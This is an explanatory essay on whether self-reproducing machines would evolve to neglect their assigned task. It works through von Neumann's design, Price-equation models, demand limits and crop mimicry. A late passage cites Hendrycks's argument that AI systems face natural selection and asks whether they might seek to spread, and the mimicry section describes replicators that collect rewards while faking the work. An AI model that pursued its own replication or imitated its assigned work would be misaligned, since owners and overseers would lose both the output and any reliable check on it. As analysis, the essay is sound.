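# Would self-reproducing machines be selected to put reproduction before the work they were built for?

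## What a self-reproducing machine is and what makes it evolve

A self-reproducing machine is a physical or software machine that makes working copies of itself from what it finds in its surroundings. Many proposals to build one have a practical motive. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin mention turning sea water into fresh water, capturing solar energy and mining asteroids. The owner would pay for one machine, which would become two, then four, then eight, and output would grow with the population.

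A self-reproducing machine's assigned task is the work its designers want from it besides making copies. Copying and the assigned task both use time, material and energy, so a machine that does more of one may have less left for the other. Some writers conclude that, over many generations, natural selection would favour machines that neglect the task. Judging that claim requires knowing how a machine can copy itself and what conditions must hold for natural selection to act on a population.

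Every self-reproducing machine needs some outside help, but the amount varies. A short program that duplicates itself relies on the computer that runs it, whereas a self-reproducing factory on an asteroid would have to do nearly everything on its own. *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin's closing chapter, separates two requirements for physical machines: production closure, the ability to make every one of their own components, and material closure, the ability to gather all the raw materials from the place where they work. Taylor and Dorin regard production closure as still unsolved for physical machines in general, and they call a physical manufacturing machine with full material closure a distant dream. Software that copies itself has existed since the 1950s.

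### Von Neumann's design

The mathematician John von Neumann presented the first rigorous design for a self-reproducing machine in a September 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He returned to it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and in a 1952–53 manuscript. Both appeared only after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed.

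Von Neumann started by asking how organisms can have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods even more complicated descendants, when machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another would seem to need a complete description of the product and the equipment to follow it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before.

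To answer this, he imagines a reservoir full of floating parts. About a dozen kinds are enough, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, units that weld and cut, and switching elements that pass signals. He puts three devices in this reservoir.

- **A, the constructor.** Someone gives A a description of any machine, coded as a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. A picks the parts it needs out of the reservoir and assembles that machine.
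- **B, the copier.** B takes any tape and makes a second one identical to it. It does not act on what the tape describes.
- **C, the controller.** C sets A to build the machine on the tape, sets B to copy the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.

Given a tape that describes some machine X, the combination A + B + C builds X and attaches a copy of the tape to it. Von Neumann's key step was to insert a tape that describes A + B + C itself. A then builds a second A + B + C, B copies the tape, and C attaches the copy to the new machine and releases them. The new machine has the same parts and tape as its parent, so it can reproduce in the same way.

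The tape does not have to contain an endless series of descriptions of itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. A reads it as instructions, and B copies it without reading it. Von Neumann could also specify A, B and C completely before anyone wrote the tape that describes them. In the 1949 version, A uses up the tape it reads, and Burks noticed that B must then make three copies, or the parent ends up without one. Rocha (2024) points out in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that living cells also use DNA in both ways, translating it into proteins and separately copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann proposed the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

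Adding a description of another device, F, to the tape's description of A + B + C gives the machine work besides reproducing itself. (The 1949 lectures call this device D.) A builds F along with the new A, B and C, and the copied tape passes on the description of F. F can be any device for which someone can write a description, so it is the natural place in the design for the assigned task. If the owner wants fresh water, F is a desalination unit.

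### What happens when the copying goes wrong

Von Neumann then supposed that one element somewhere in the system changes at random. The result depends on where.

| Where the change falls | The machine itself | Its descendants |
|---|---|---|
| The body of A, B or C | Usually cannot complete a copy | Usually none |
| The tape, where it describes A, B or C | Makes one generation of altered offspring | The offspring are usually sterile |
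| The body of F | Does its task differently or not at all | Unaffected, because the tape still describes the old F |
| The tape, where it describes F | Still has the old F | Build an altered device, F′, and copy themselves as before |

Von Neumann did not discuss damage to the body of F. That row follows from Rocha's observation that offspring inherit only changes to the description. The word "usually" in the other rows is von Neumann's own qualification, which allows for an occasional change to A, B or C that is harmless or even speeds up the copying.

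A fault in the copying equipment tends to disappear, because the machine that inherits it leaves no working copies. A fault in the description of F can persist, because A, B and C would work exactly as before whether F′ was a better desalination unit, a leaking one or scrap. Von Neumann welcomed this freedom. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the mid-century work, he wanted machines that could perform difficult tasks, and he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. Changes in F could give a line of machines new abilities, but they could also remove the ability its designers wanted, and random changes to a working device are more likely to harm it than to improve it.

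Von Neumann compared F to an enzyme, which a cell makes from a gene that also gets copied. The comparison holds for inheritance, but an enzyme normally does something for the cell, and a cell with a broken enzyme often dies or divides more slowly. A desalination unit does nothing for A, B or C. Unless someone arranges for fresh water to help the machine reproduce, its descendants can lose the unit and reproduce just as well.

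Von Neumann's design proves that copies can inherit changes, but it does not show one strain displacing another, so it is not yet natural selection. In the reservoir the parts never run out, and he left fuel and energy for later. His manuscript of 1952–53 moves the design to an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. One machine and its tape would fill roughly 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, with some simplifications, came only in 1995. Taylor and Dorin remark that a machine in this grid can produce parts from nothing. Von Neumann also had each machine build its successor at a fixed displacement from itself, large enough that no two machines in the line ever overlap. A machine that makes F′ therefore takes nothing from a machine that makes F.

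He knew that this was missing. In a very short section at the end of the manuscript's first chapter, he noted that independent machines on the grid could conflict over location, and that in the theory of natural selection such conflicts are an important mechanism of evolution. He thought the conditions might be complicated but that they "deserve study". He died in 1957 without completing the manuscript.

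### Natural selection and fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short statement of what selection needs in 1970. It comes to three conditions on a population:

1. its members differ from one another;
2. some of these differences affect how many offspring a member leaves;
3. offspring resemble their parents in these differences.

Where all three hold, the population's make-up changes from one generation to the next. Lewontin's conditions do not require genes, cells or life, so they apply to machines too. Von Neumann's tape provides heritable variation, meaning differences between machines that pass to their copies, which satisfies the first condition and most of the third. Whether those differences affect the number of offspring depends on the machines' surroundings and on how long each design takes to copy itself. Von Neumann asked whether a changed machine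 could still reproduce, but not how fast it would do so.

Fitness is the name for this second condition put as a number: the average rate at which a type of machine leaves copies that themselves go on to copy. The last clause matters, because a machine that turns out a thousand sterile copies has a fitness of zero. Suppose that one machine of type 1 leaves on average w₁ working machines a generation later, counting itself if it still runs, and that one machine of type 2 leaves w₂. If type 1 makes up a share p of the population now, its share in the next generation is

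p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂).

Each generation multiplies the ratio of type 1 to type 2 by w₁/w₂, so small differences in fitness add up quickly. Suppose two types start in equal numbers, one with a fitness of 2.0 and the other with 1.9 because it needs slightly longer to build a copy. The slower type falls from half of the population to about 7 percent after 50 generations and about 0.6 percent after 100.

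Lewontin's conditions do not include scarcity. In this example, both types keep multiplying, but the slower one makes up a shrinking share of the total. Matter, energy, space or computing power can limit how many machines exist. Once the total can no longer grow, the slower type's shrinking share means its numbers also fall, until it disappears.

Fitness also does not measure how good a machine's owner considers it. In the 1952–53 manuscript, von Neumann asked whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient to more efficient types, and he conceded that the question needed a clearer meaning of "efficiency" first. For a machine built to make fresh water, the word has at least two meanings, since the machine can be efficient at making water or at making copies of itself. Selection acts on the water-making only so far as it changes the rate of copying.

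A population can lose its assigned task in two ways. If the task has no effect on reproduction, machines with a broken F are as fit as the rest, so selection does not remove errors in F and they accumulate. If the task slows reproduction, machines that have lost it copy faster, and selection spreads the loss.

### Machines that copy, evolve and manufacture

Taylor and Dorin classify work on self-reproducing machines by the builders' goals. Standard-replicators are meant only to make faithful copies of themselves. Evo-replicators (short for evolvable self-replicators) pass on heritable changes and can acquire abilities that their designers never gave them. Maker-replicators manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves. Von Neumann's machine with its device F both evolves and manufactures, so Taylor and Dorin call it an evo-maker-replicator.

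People who work on evo-replicators are mostly programmers who hope that evolution will produce something new, in some cases advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on maker-replicators mostly have physical manufacturing in mind and see evolution as a danger to design out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that an architecture simpler than von Neumann's could copy itself without any capacity to evolve. But the two labels only describe what the builders intend, and a machine intended as a maker-replicator will still evolve if some of its copying errors are heritable, leave it able to copy itself, and change how fast it does so.

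### A worry older than computers

The idea that machines might evolve appeared soon after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and the English writer Samuel Butler took it up in the 1860s. According to *The Next Evolution*, Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* raised the prospect that people would become the servants of machines, perhaps well kept, for as long as the machines needed them for maintenance and reproduction. His later novel *Erewhon* describes machines as parasites that benefit when people unwittingly help them evolve. Butler's machines thus depend on people to reproduce, unlike machines that draw on a reservoir of free parts. The economist Alfred Marshall and the novelist George Eliot also wrote about evolving machines. Most of the early authors thought the rise of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Of those Taylor and Dorin review, only Karel Čapek, in his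 play *R.U.R.*, gave much attention to the possibility that people might control the robots' reproduction.

These writers mainly feared that machines would outgrow humanity. Nils Aall Barricelli brought a narrower question into the laboratory, whether evolving machines can keep doing a job. *From Idea to Reality* describes his work. In 1953 he used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to run what were probably the first experiments in artificial evolution. His "organisms" were patterns of whole numbers on a strip of squares. In the simplest version, a number n copied itself n squares along, and when two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. In later versions, a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby, and groups of numbers emerged that reproduced together.

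Barricelli then wondered whether he could select organisms "able to perform a specific task assigned to them". For experiments in 1959 and 1960 he chose a simple game, Tac Tix, and read a stretch of sixteen numbers in each organism as a strategy for playing it. When two organisms tried to copy themselves into the same place, they played, and the result decided which of them got it. In several runs a growing fraction of the organisms played with some skill. The results varied from run to run, and in at least one a parasite evolved that stopped its hosts from improving further. Barricelli had made reproduction depend on the task, so his modest success is evidence about tasks that help an organism reproduce, and we can learn little from it about a desalination unit that brings its machine no advantage.

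Sixty years later, Taylor and Dorin still list how "to provide a drive towards performing specific tasks" as a key open question for machines that both manufacture and evolve. They say that natural selection by itself favours machines that survive and reproduce well. Researchers have yet to learn how to direct it towards human needs reliably and without harmful side effects.

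## The argument that selection favours copying over the assigned task

The case for expecting self-reproducing machines to lose their assigned task has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The machines copy themselves, generation after generation.
2. Some copies differ from their originals and pass the difference on to their own copies.
3. Some of these differences change how much effort a machine puts into its assigned task.
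4. Whatever effort a machine spends on the task, it cannot spend on copying.
5. Doing the task brings a machine no extra copies.
6. Therefore, types that neglect the task come to predominate.

Premises 1 to 3 apply Lewontin's conditions to a single trait, the effort a machine puts into its job. By themselves they imply only that this trait can evolve. Premises 4 and 5 add that selection favours less effort. The conclusion follows if all five premises hold for long enough and no accident wipes out the types that neglect their job while they are still rare.

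### What each premise excludes

The machine Moore (1956) proposed in *Artificial Living Plants* is a good test case. It would stand on a seashore, take its materials from air, sea water and sand, run on sunlight and build copies of itself. Its owners would harvest it for a useful material, as farmers harvest cotton. Moore thought fresh water would be an excellent product.

Premise 1 excludes machines built in a factory. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben discuss a machine that would build copies of itself on the Moon. They sort the options by whether a central plant or the machines themselves do the building, and by whether the copies are identical or varied. If a central plant builds the machines, people can stop all reproduction by closing it. Ellery and Eiben call this the most aggressive safeguard but reject it as impractical, because it gives up the exponential growth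 that makes self-reproducing machines attractive. In their lunar plan, each machine would make two copies per generation, which yields about two million machines in thirteen generations. The section on people who control the copying covers less drastic arrangements.

Premise 2 excludes perfect copying. Moore wanted each generation of his plants to work from the same blueprints because he thought this was safer, at least at the beginning, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Von Neumann, by contrast, wanted his machines to evolve. The section on exact copying discusses whether engineers could build Moore's version and whether its copying would stay exact.

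Premise 3 requires that some heritable change can weaken the task and leave the copying intact. Von Neumann's design satisfies this premise because it describes F separately. An engineer could instead link the task to the copying equipment so that a fault in one disables the other. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida, a software world of self-copying programs, which indicate that a program can copy itself but still be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying. They suggest that engineers might design physical machines with the same property. The section on machines that guard their own purpose covers whether such a design would escape the argument.

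Premise 4 excludes tasks that take no resources away from copying, and tasks that are the same work as copying. Moore describes a plant that uses magnesium as its main structural material and can be its own crop, so making more magnesium and making more plants are one job. The argument does apply to another of Moore's examples, a plant that extracts gold from sea water, refines it and casts it into ingots. The gold is "not useful to the plant itself", and the sunlight used to make ingots can't be used to build new plants. The section on replicating molecules and engineered microbes shows how often real replicators' tasks take resources from copying in this way.

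Premise 5 excludes every arrangement in which doing the task brings a machine enough extra copies to make up for the effort. Evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed solutions to a problem, are the familiar example. *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (2021) classes them as artificial selection, because a structured procedure decides which solutions reproduce, and contrasts them with self-replicating programs, which undergo natural selection. Ellery and Eiben describe a physical counterpart called EvoSphere, an ecosystem of evolving robots in which only robots that perform their desired function may replicate. An idle robot there saves effort but leaves no copies.

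Moore's gold plants have no such link. He expected them to multiply until gold lost its scarcity value, so they would keep spreading after demand for gold had collapsed. The argument would also work with a weaker premise. A task that brings a machine some extra copies can still disappear if the same effort would have made more copies directly. The next section adds demand to the argument, and the experiments with software organisms and robots compare populations that gain from a task with populations that don't.

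### Workers and idlers

A simple model shows how fast neglect could spread if the premises held. Suppose that a line of machines grows at rate r when it does nothing but copy. A worker spends a share w of its effort on the task, so its line grows at r(1 − w). An idler spends nothing on the task, and its line grows at r. (From here on, w stands for work and f for fitness.) If there are W₀ workers and I₀ idlers at the start, then after time t there are

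W = W₀·exp(r(1 − w)t) workers and I = I₀·exp(rt) idlers.

Dividing the second expression by the first gives

I/W = (I₀/W₀)·exp(rwt).

The ratio of idlers to workers therefore grows at the rate rw, which is the growth each worker gives up. If the idlers double every day and the task takes a tenth of a worker's effort (w = 0.1), the ratio doubles every 1/w = 10 days. If one machine in a million is an idler at the start, the ratio must double about twenty times for the idlers to match the workers in number, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. This takes about 200 days.

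| Day | Idlers among all machines | Share of the population's effort going to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 150 | 3% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 51% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

The owner would notice almost nothing for five months. An inspector who checked a thousand machines on day 100 would expect to find one idler. Most of the loss would come between day 150 and day 250.

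These numbers are only an illustration. No physical machine of this kind doubles daily, and the speed depends heavily on w. With the same start, parity takes about 40 days if the task uses half of a worker's effort and about 2,000 days if it uses a hundredth. The model also has no limits on growth. A million workers growing for 200 days would become about 10⁶⁰ machines, far more than there are atoms in the Earth.

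A resource limit does not necessarily stop idlers from displacing workers. Suppose that crowding destroys machines of both types at the same rate d. Workers then grow at r(1 − w) − d and idlers at r − d, so idlers still grow faster by rw. This advantage lasts only while machines keep reproducing. If the population fills the available space and every machine keeps running, no new machines are built and the ratio of idlers to workers stays the same.

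A growing population fills its space in few generations, which gives idlers little time to gain on workers. Moore calculated that plants with a reproduction time of one year would number more than a billion after 30 years, and he thought they would soon fill up the oceans and the continents. If the task takes a tenth of the effort, the ratio of idlers to workers in the model increases only about tenfold while the workers grow from one machine to a billion. Over the thirteen generations of Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan, it would increase about fourfold. Unless an idler arises among the first few machines, growth alone hardly threatens the task. The danger comes from a long period afterwards in which machines wear out and new copies replace them. A summary of the 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* lists such turnover among the requirements for large cumulative selection,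 which are many generations of faithful inheritance, a continuing source of new variation, and frequent birth of a significant fraction of the population.

The two types in the model also differ only in speed. Freitas and Merkle cite the biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that a replicator's success depends on how many copies it makes, how accurate they are and how long it lasts. A fault that disables the desalination unit and also shortens the machine's life might give no advantage at all. When inaccurate copying makes mutations frequent, a slower type whose altered offspring still copy well can beat a faster type whose altered offspring mostly copy badly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest, and notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. If idleness made a design more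 vulnerable to mutation, workers could persist despite copying more slowly.

### The Price equation

In the two-type model, a worker's copies are always workers. But von Neumann's machines can also lose F through a copying error, so a model of their evolution has to include such errors as well as selection. George Price found a way to do this in 1970. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) explains that his equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The equation holds whatever the population consists of, so it covers machines as well as organisms.

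Sort the machines into types and number them i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Type i has a share pᵢ of the population, a fitness fᵢ and a trait value zᵢ, which could be the effort it gives to the task. The average trait is z̄ = Σpᵢzᵢ and the average fitness is f̄ = Σpᵢfᵢ. A generation later, the descendants of type i make up the share

pᵢ′ = pᵢfᵢ/f̄.

Let zᵢ′ be the average trait among those descendants. Mann stresses that descendants count under their ancestor's type even if they have changed. An idler that a worker produces by mistake therefore lowers the workers' zᵢ′ and does not count as a descendant of the idlers. The change in the population's average is

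Δz̄ = Σpᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σpᵢzᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σpᵢ′zᵢ splits this change in two:

Δz̄ = Σ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σpᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

Now replace pᵢ′ with pᵢfᵢ/f̄ in both sums. The first becomes the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by average fitness. (A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is negative when machines with more of the trait leave fewer copies.) The second becomes the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves. Writing Δzᵢ for zᵢ′ − zᵢ, and E for an average over the population, gives the Price equation:

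Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(fΔz)/f̄.

The average trait changes because some types leave more copies than others and because copies differ from their parents. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls the second effect, E(fΔz), the transmission bias.

The covariance term measures selection against a task that slows copying. On the day when workers and idlers are equally common, an idler leaves 2 machines and a worker leaves 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Their effort values are 0 and 0.1, so the covariance between fitness and effort is about −0.0033, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.93 gives −0.0017. Average effort therefore falls from 5.00 to 4.83 percent in a day, even though every copy is perfect and the transmission term is zero. When only one machine in a million is idle, the daily fall is about 250,000 times smaller because effort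 varies so little across the population.

A task that costs nothing can disappear through the transmission term instead. Let z be 1 for a machine with a working desalination unit and 0 for one with a broken unit, and let both leave the same number of copies. The covariance is zero. If a fraction u of the copies of a working machine come out with a broken unit, and no broken unit ever repairs itself, the equation reduces to

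Δz̄ = −u·z̄.

The share of working machines shrinks by the fraction u each generation until almost none remain. This decline does not depend on premise 4.

Better copying affects the two causes very differently. If a population starts with only workers and copies replace their parents once a day, the difference shows in how long it takes until half of the machines no longer do the task.

| Copies in which an error disables the task | If the task costs nothing | If the task takes a tenth of the effort |
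|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 days | 61 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,900 years | 161 days |

Making copying errors a thousand times rarer delays the loss of a task a thousandfold if the task doesn't slow reproduction, but less than threefold if it does. In the second case, once a few machines have stopped doing the task, they reproduce faster than the rest and spread without any further errors. The lower row assumes a population large enough for such errors to occur regularly.

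The terms can also oppose each other. Suppose machines with a broken unit leave a tenth fewer copies than the rest. Selection then removes them while copying errors produce more, and with one error per thousand copies, the broken machines settle at about one in a hundred. *Natural selection. III* describes this kind of outcome as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. The task survives indefinitely, with a small and constant rate of failure. Reversing premise 5 is enough to produce this result, with the same copying errors as before.

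Harris shows that when z is fitness itself and there is no mutation, average fitness rises by Var(f)/f̄ in each generation, where Var(f) is the variance of fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay the same, a result that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the model of workers and idlers, average fitness rises from 1.87 to 2 as the share of effort spent on the task falls from 10 percent to zero. The population becomes about 7 percent better at copying, while its owner loses all of the output. Harris adds that with mutation, average fitness need not rise.

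This argument does not predict what real machines will do. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the equation is a mathematical equivalence, another way of writing the total change, so it holds whether the machines keep their task or lose it. A forecast requires knowing how much the task reduces reproduction, how often copying errors occur and what benefit, if any, the task brings, all of which depend on the machines' design and surroundings.

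### Three meanings of "prioritise"

The claim that selection makes machines put reproduction first can be about how they divide their effort, what their behaviour seems to aim at, or what they want.

The five premises establish the claim about effort. In the model, w is a share of time or energy that an engineer could measure. An idler puts reproduction first only in the sense that its desalination unit draws no power. It can otherwise be identical to a worker, and the owner still loses the water.

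Machines can appear to pursue reproduction without planning to. Moore suggested giving his plants a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where their owners could easily harvest them. A plant that inherits a broken version of this tendency stays at sea, misses the harvest and goes on copying itself. After enough harvests, most of the plants at sea would descend from plants like this, and an observer might well say that they avoid the harvesters, even if they cannot detect them.

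In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin describe the general result that natural selection leads to replicators whose existence, design and behaviour can all be explained by how they promote survival and reproduction. A plant needs only a single loss to stay at sea, but dodging a harvester that comes looking for it would take a series of improvements, each heritable and useful for copying. Premises 1 to 5 do not guarantee that a machine's tape can supply these improvements, since breaking a device is much easier than inventing one.

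A machine could put effort into copying itself without wanting to reproduce. In the ordinary sense of the word, a machine wants more copies of itself if it represents that outcome in some way and chooses actions because it expects them to bring the outcome about. A bacterium puts most of its resources into growth and division, and biologists explain this without attributing desires to it. The argument needs at least two more premises to show that a machine wants copies. The first is that the machine can represent outcomes and choose between actions accordingly. The second is that selection has made copying the outcome the machine seeks, rather than something that usually leads to copying. Animals, for example, seek food and mates without any idea of how many descendants they will have.

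Taylor and Dorin are more willing to speak of goals. They call survival and reproduction the underlying goals of all species, and they regard open-ended evolution, the kind that keeps producing new adaptations, as a potential route to machines with true agency. The first claim describes what organisms' behaviour achieves better than it describes what they want. The second is about what evolution might eventually produce, and a population of idlers whose desalination units no longer work would be very far from true agency. Harris avoids talk of goals. In his model of AI systems that design their successors, he treats each successor as a mechanical product of the program and the computer it runs on. He considers it unhelpful there to assign intentions to machines, and his mathematics of selection works just as well without them.

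*The Selfish Machine* asks why a superior intelligence might want to dominate people. For alien life, it offers the natural answer that such beings may well have evolved by natural selection. A forum post with the same title sets out the usual reassurance that AI systems did not evolve, so they need no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them. The post then questions this, citing Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection. If he is right, selection could change which systems become common and how they spend their resources. Whether those systems would also want to survive or spread depends on how they represent outcomes and which outcomes they seek.

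## Why it matters whether demand limits the number of copies

A factory makes another kettle when it expects someone to buy one. The buyer wants hot water, and the money they pay covers the steel, electricity and labour for the next kettle. A kettle that cannot heat water might be cheaper to make, but it soon goes out of production. Kettles are under a demand-based limit, which means that a design gets the resources for more copies only to the extent that someone wants its task done.

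Demand does not limit the number of Moore's gold plants, which live on sea water, sand and sunlight. Premise 5 of the argument, that doing the task brings a machine no extra copies, is true of the plants but not of the kettles. Many possible machines fall in between, because they can find some of what they need but must get the rest from people.

### Gathering and earning

A small change to the model of workers and idlers covers all these cases. As before, w is the share of its effort that a machine gives to the task. The rest goes to gathering what copying requires, such as metal and energy. Let a be the amount of this copying resource that one unit of effort gathers directly, and b the amount that one unit of task effort earns from those who want the task done. The machine's line then grows at the rate

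growth = r[a(1 − w) + bw] = r[a + (b − a)w],

where r converts resources into copies. The right-hand form shows that more work on the task speeds up growth only if b exceeds a. The earlier model is the special case with a = 1 and b = 0, which describes machines that nobody rewards.

An idler's line grows at ra, so the ratio of idlers to workers grows at rw(a − b). Suppose again that idlers double every day, a = 1, and the task takes a tenth of a worker's effort.

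| Earnings per unit of task effort (b) | Ratio of idlers to workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | doubles every 10 days |
| 0.5 | doubles every 20 days |
| 0.9 | doubles every 100 days |
| 1 | stays the same |
| 2 | halves every 10 days |

If the owner rewards the task with half of what the machine could have gathered in the same time, the task will still be lost, only later. To keep it, the owner can raise the reward, b, or lower the amount the machine can gather for itself, a, by making the machine depend on something it cannot find on its own. If a is zero, a machine that skips the task cannot copy itself, so any positive b is enough.

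RepRap, a real 3D printer, comes close to this arrangement. It makes many of its own plastic parts, and people buy the motors and screws and assemble the copy. Jones, Haufe and colleagues explain in *RepRap* that people have a reason to do this because the printer can also make other things they want. Its designers modelled it on the partnership between flowers and insects. RepRap provides consumer goods to the people it needs to reproduce, much as clover provides nectar to bees. Jones and colleagues estimated that people had made about 2,500 RepRaps in a year and a half.

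RepRap is a weak test of the argument, though, because the same nozzle prints coat hooks and printer parts. A fault that spoils the coat hooks will often spoil the copy as well, whereas a desalination unit can fail without affecting the equipment that copies it. The spread of RepRap shows that people will help a useful machine to reproduce, but not how well their demand would protect a task unrelated to copying.

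### Diminishing returns

Because a and b are constants in the model, selection pushes the share of effort either down to zero or up to one. In practice, the first litre of fresh water is worth more to a thirsty village than the thousandth. Suppose that a machine's earnings are bw − cw² instead of bw, so that each extra unit of effort earns less than the one before. Growth is then fastest when the last unit of task effort earns exactly what gathering would have brought:

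w = (b − a)/(2c).

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, this share is a quarter. A machine built to spend half of its effort on the task would grow no faster than one that spent none, and both would grow more slowly than one that spent a quarter. So if b starts out above a, selection keeps some of the work on the task, but it can still remove much of what the designers built in.

Returns also diminish when more machines serve the same customers. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006), the engineer who invented RepRap, imagines an injection moulder that makes 10,000 combs an hour and a printer that makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days, the printers would make more combs than the moulder, "assuming people give them house-room". By then there would be about 260,000 printers, and few people would find room for another one, or spend an afternoon assembling it,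 to get one more comb a day.

Bowyer also expects copying to push prices down. Someone who buys a RepRap for €1,000 can sell copies for €900, their buyers can sell copies for €800, and so on until the price reaches the cost of the raw materials, which he hoped would be about €300. He predicts that the prices of goods made by the RepRap will fall in the same way. Self-reproducing machines are therefore especially likely to lower b as they multiply.

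If machines cannot gather what they need to reproduce, satisfied demand does not select against doing the work they were built for. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an economy whose owners want 200 units of fish and coconuts, while their machines could produce 10,000. The machines stand idle and nobody pays for more of them. The economy shrinks, but the idle machines cannot multiply on their own, and when one wears out, its owner has no reason to replace it with one that cannot fish.

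Machines that can gather for themselves go on multiplying after customers have enough. Suppose that the sea holds a million of them, that customers hand over a total of 1,000 units of copying resource a day, and that a full day's gathering brings one unit. If too many machines work, each receives less for its work than it could gather in the same time, so idlers multiply faster. If too few work, each receives more, and workers multiply faster. The two types are in balance when the machines together spend 1,000 machine-days a day on the task. With w = 0.1, this means 10,000 workers and 990,000 idlers. Demand preserves only as much of the task as customers supply resource for, and the other 99 percent of the machines use up material and space without helping anyone.

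### Why a full sea is not enough

Running out of resources also stops a population from growing. The number of machines then stays constant, as it does when demand sets the limit, but the two limits differ in how they determine which machine gets the next free place.

Suppose a sea can hold a million plants. One is an idler, the rest are workers with w = 0.1, and no customer rewards the work. Each day 1 percent of the plants wear out, whatever their type, and new copies take their places. A type's chance of filling a vacancy depends on how many plants it has and how fast they copy. While idlers are rare, a worker leaves on average 0.01 copies a day, just enough to make up for the losses. An idler copies faster by a factor of 1/0.9, so it leaves about 0.0111 copies a day.

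The ratio of idlers to workers therefore grows by about 0.11 percent a day. Going from one idler per million workers to equal numbers takes about ln(1,000,000)/0.0011, or roughly 12,500 days. This is about 34 years, compared with 200 days in the earlier example, where the population doubled daily without limit.

| Machines lost per day | Years to parity if the task takes a tenth of the effort | Years to parity if the task takes half of the effort |
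|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 34 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 340 | 40 |
| None | Never | Never |

These times run from the appearance of an idler whose line survives. A lone idler has only a slight advantage, so if 1 percent of the plants wear out daily and w = 0.1, its line has about a nine in ten chance of dying out by accident while it is still rare. The lines of the first few idlers would probably die out this way, but as long as copying errors produce new idlers, one line will eventually survive and spread.

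A resource limit thus slows the loss without reversing it. The longer the machines last, the slower the loss, and if none ever wears out, selection stops. But if plants took their neighbours apart for materials, places would open up much faster, and a plant that copied quickly could displace one that still worked.

### Quotas

An owner can also set the limit, for example by designing the machines to stop copying whenever their count reaches a million. If each vacant place goes to the first machine that fills it, this limit has the same effect as the full sea. Idlers copy faster, so they fill more than their share of the places, and the times in the table still apply.

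Under a different rule for filling places, each machine might build exactly one successor, just before it wears out. Copying faster would then bring no advantage, and machines would stop doing the task only because of copying errors, as happens when a task doesn't hinder reproduction. If one copy in a thousand had an error that disabled the task, and each machine worked for 100 days, half of the machines would no longer do the task after about 190 years.

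The owner could also give vacant places only to copies of machines that had delivered fresh water. The ceiling might still be a million, but the quota would now work as a demand-based limit, because a machine would have to do its task to leave a copy. Someone would have to tell real deliveries from false ones, and the section on controlled reproduction covers whether people can do this reliably.

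### Crops, feral populations and weeds

Farmers have relied on self-reproducing organisms for thousands of years, and Bowyer describes agriculture as a technology founded on self-copying machines. He calls the domestic chicken the most evolutionarily successful bird and attributes that success solely to its relationship with people. People feed and shelter chickens that lay well or fatten quickly, and breed more from them.

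Cereals show more clearly what demand can change. Wild grasses drop their ripe seeds, which sow themselves. Early farmers gathered the grain that was still on the stalk and sowed some of it the next year, so plants that held on to their seeds left more descendants in the fields. In the model's terms, b exceeded a for a plant in a farmer's field. On abandoned land, where nobody sows, b is zero and a plant that holds on to its seeds is at a disadvantage.

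Maize rarely lasts long in the wild because its kernels stay fixed to the cob. Rice can survive more easily without farmers. In many regions weedy rice descends from cultivated rice, but it drops much of its grain before the harvest, and that grain comes up the following season without being planted. This happens even in fields where people are growing rice because they want it. Demand for a crop therefore doesn't keep a plant at the task of feeding people if the plant can reproduce better in another way.

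Other weeds benefit from the farmer's demand without satisfying it. In Asian rice fields, farmers weeding by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they recognised and missed the plants that looked most like young rice. Over many generations, some strains came to resemble rice closely in colour and posture, which biologists call crop mimicry. The farmer gives such a weed space, water and fertiliser, believing it is rice.

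In the model, b is a payment for effort spent on the task. A mimic collects this payment while putting no effort into the task (w = 0). A limit based on demand therefore protects the task only to the extent that the people paying can tell it from an imitation.

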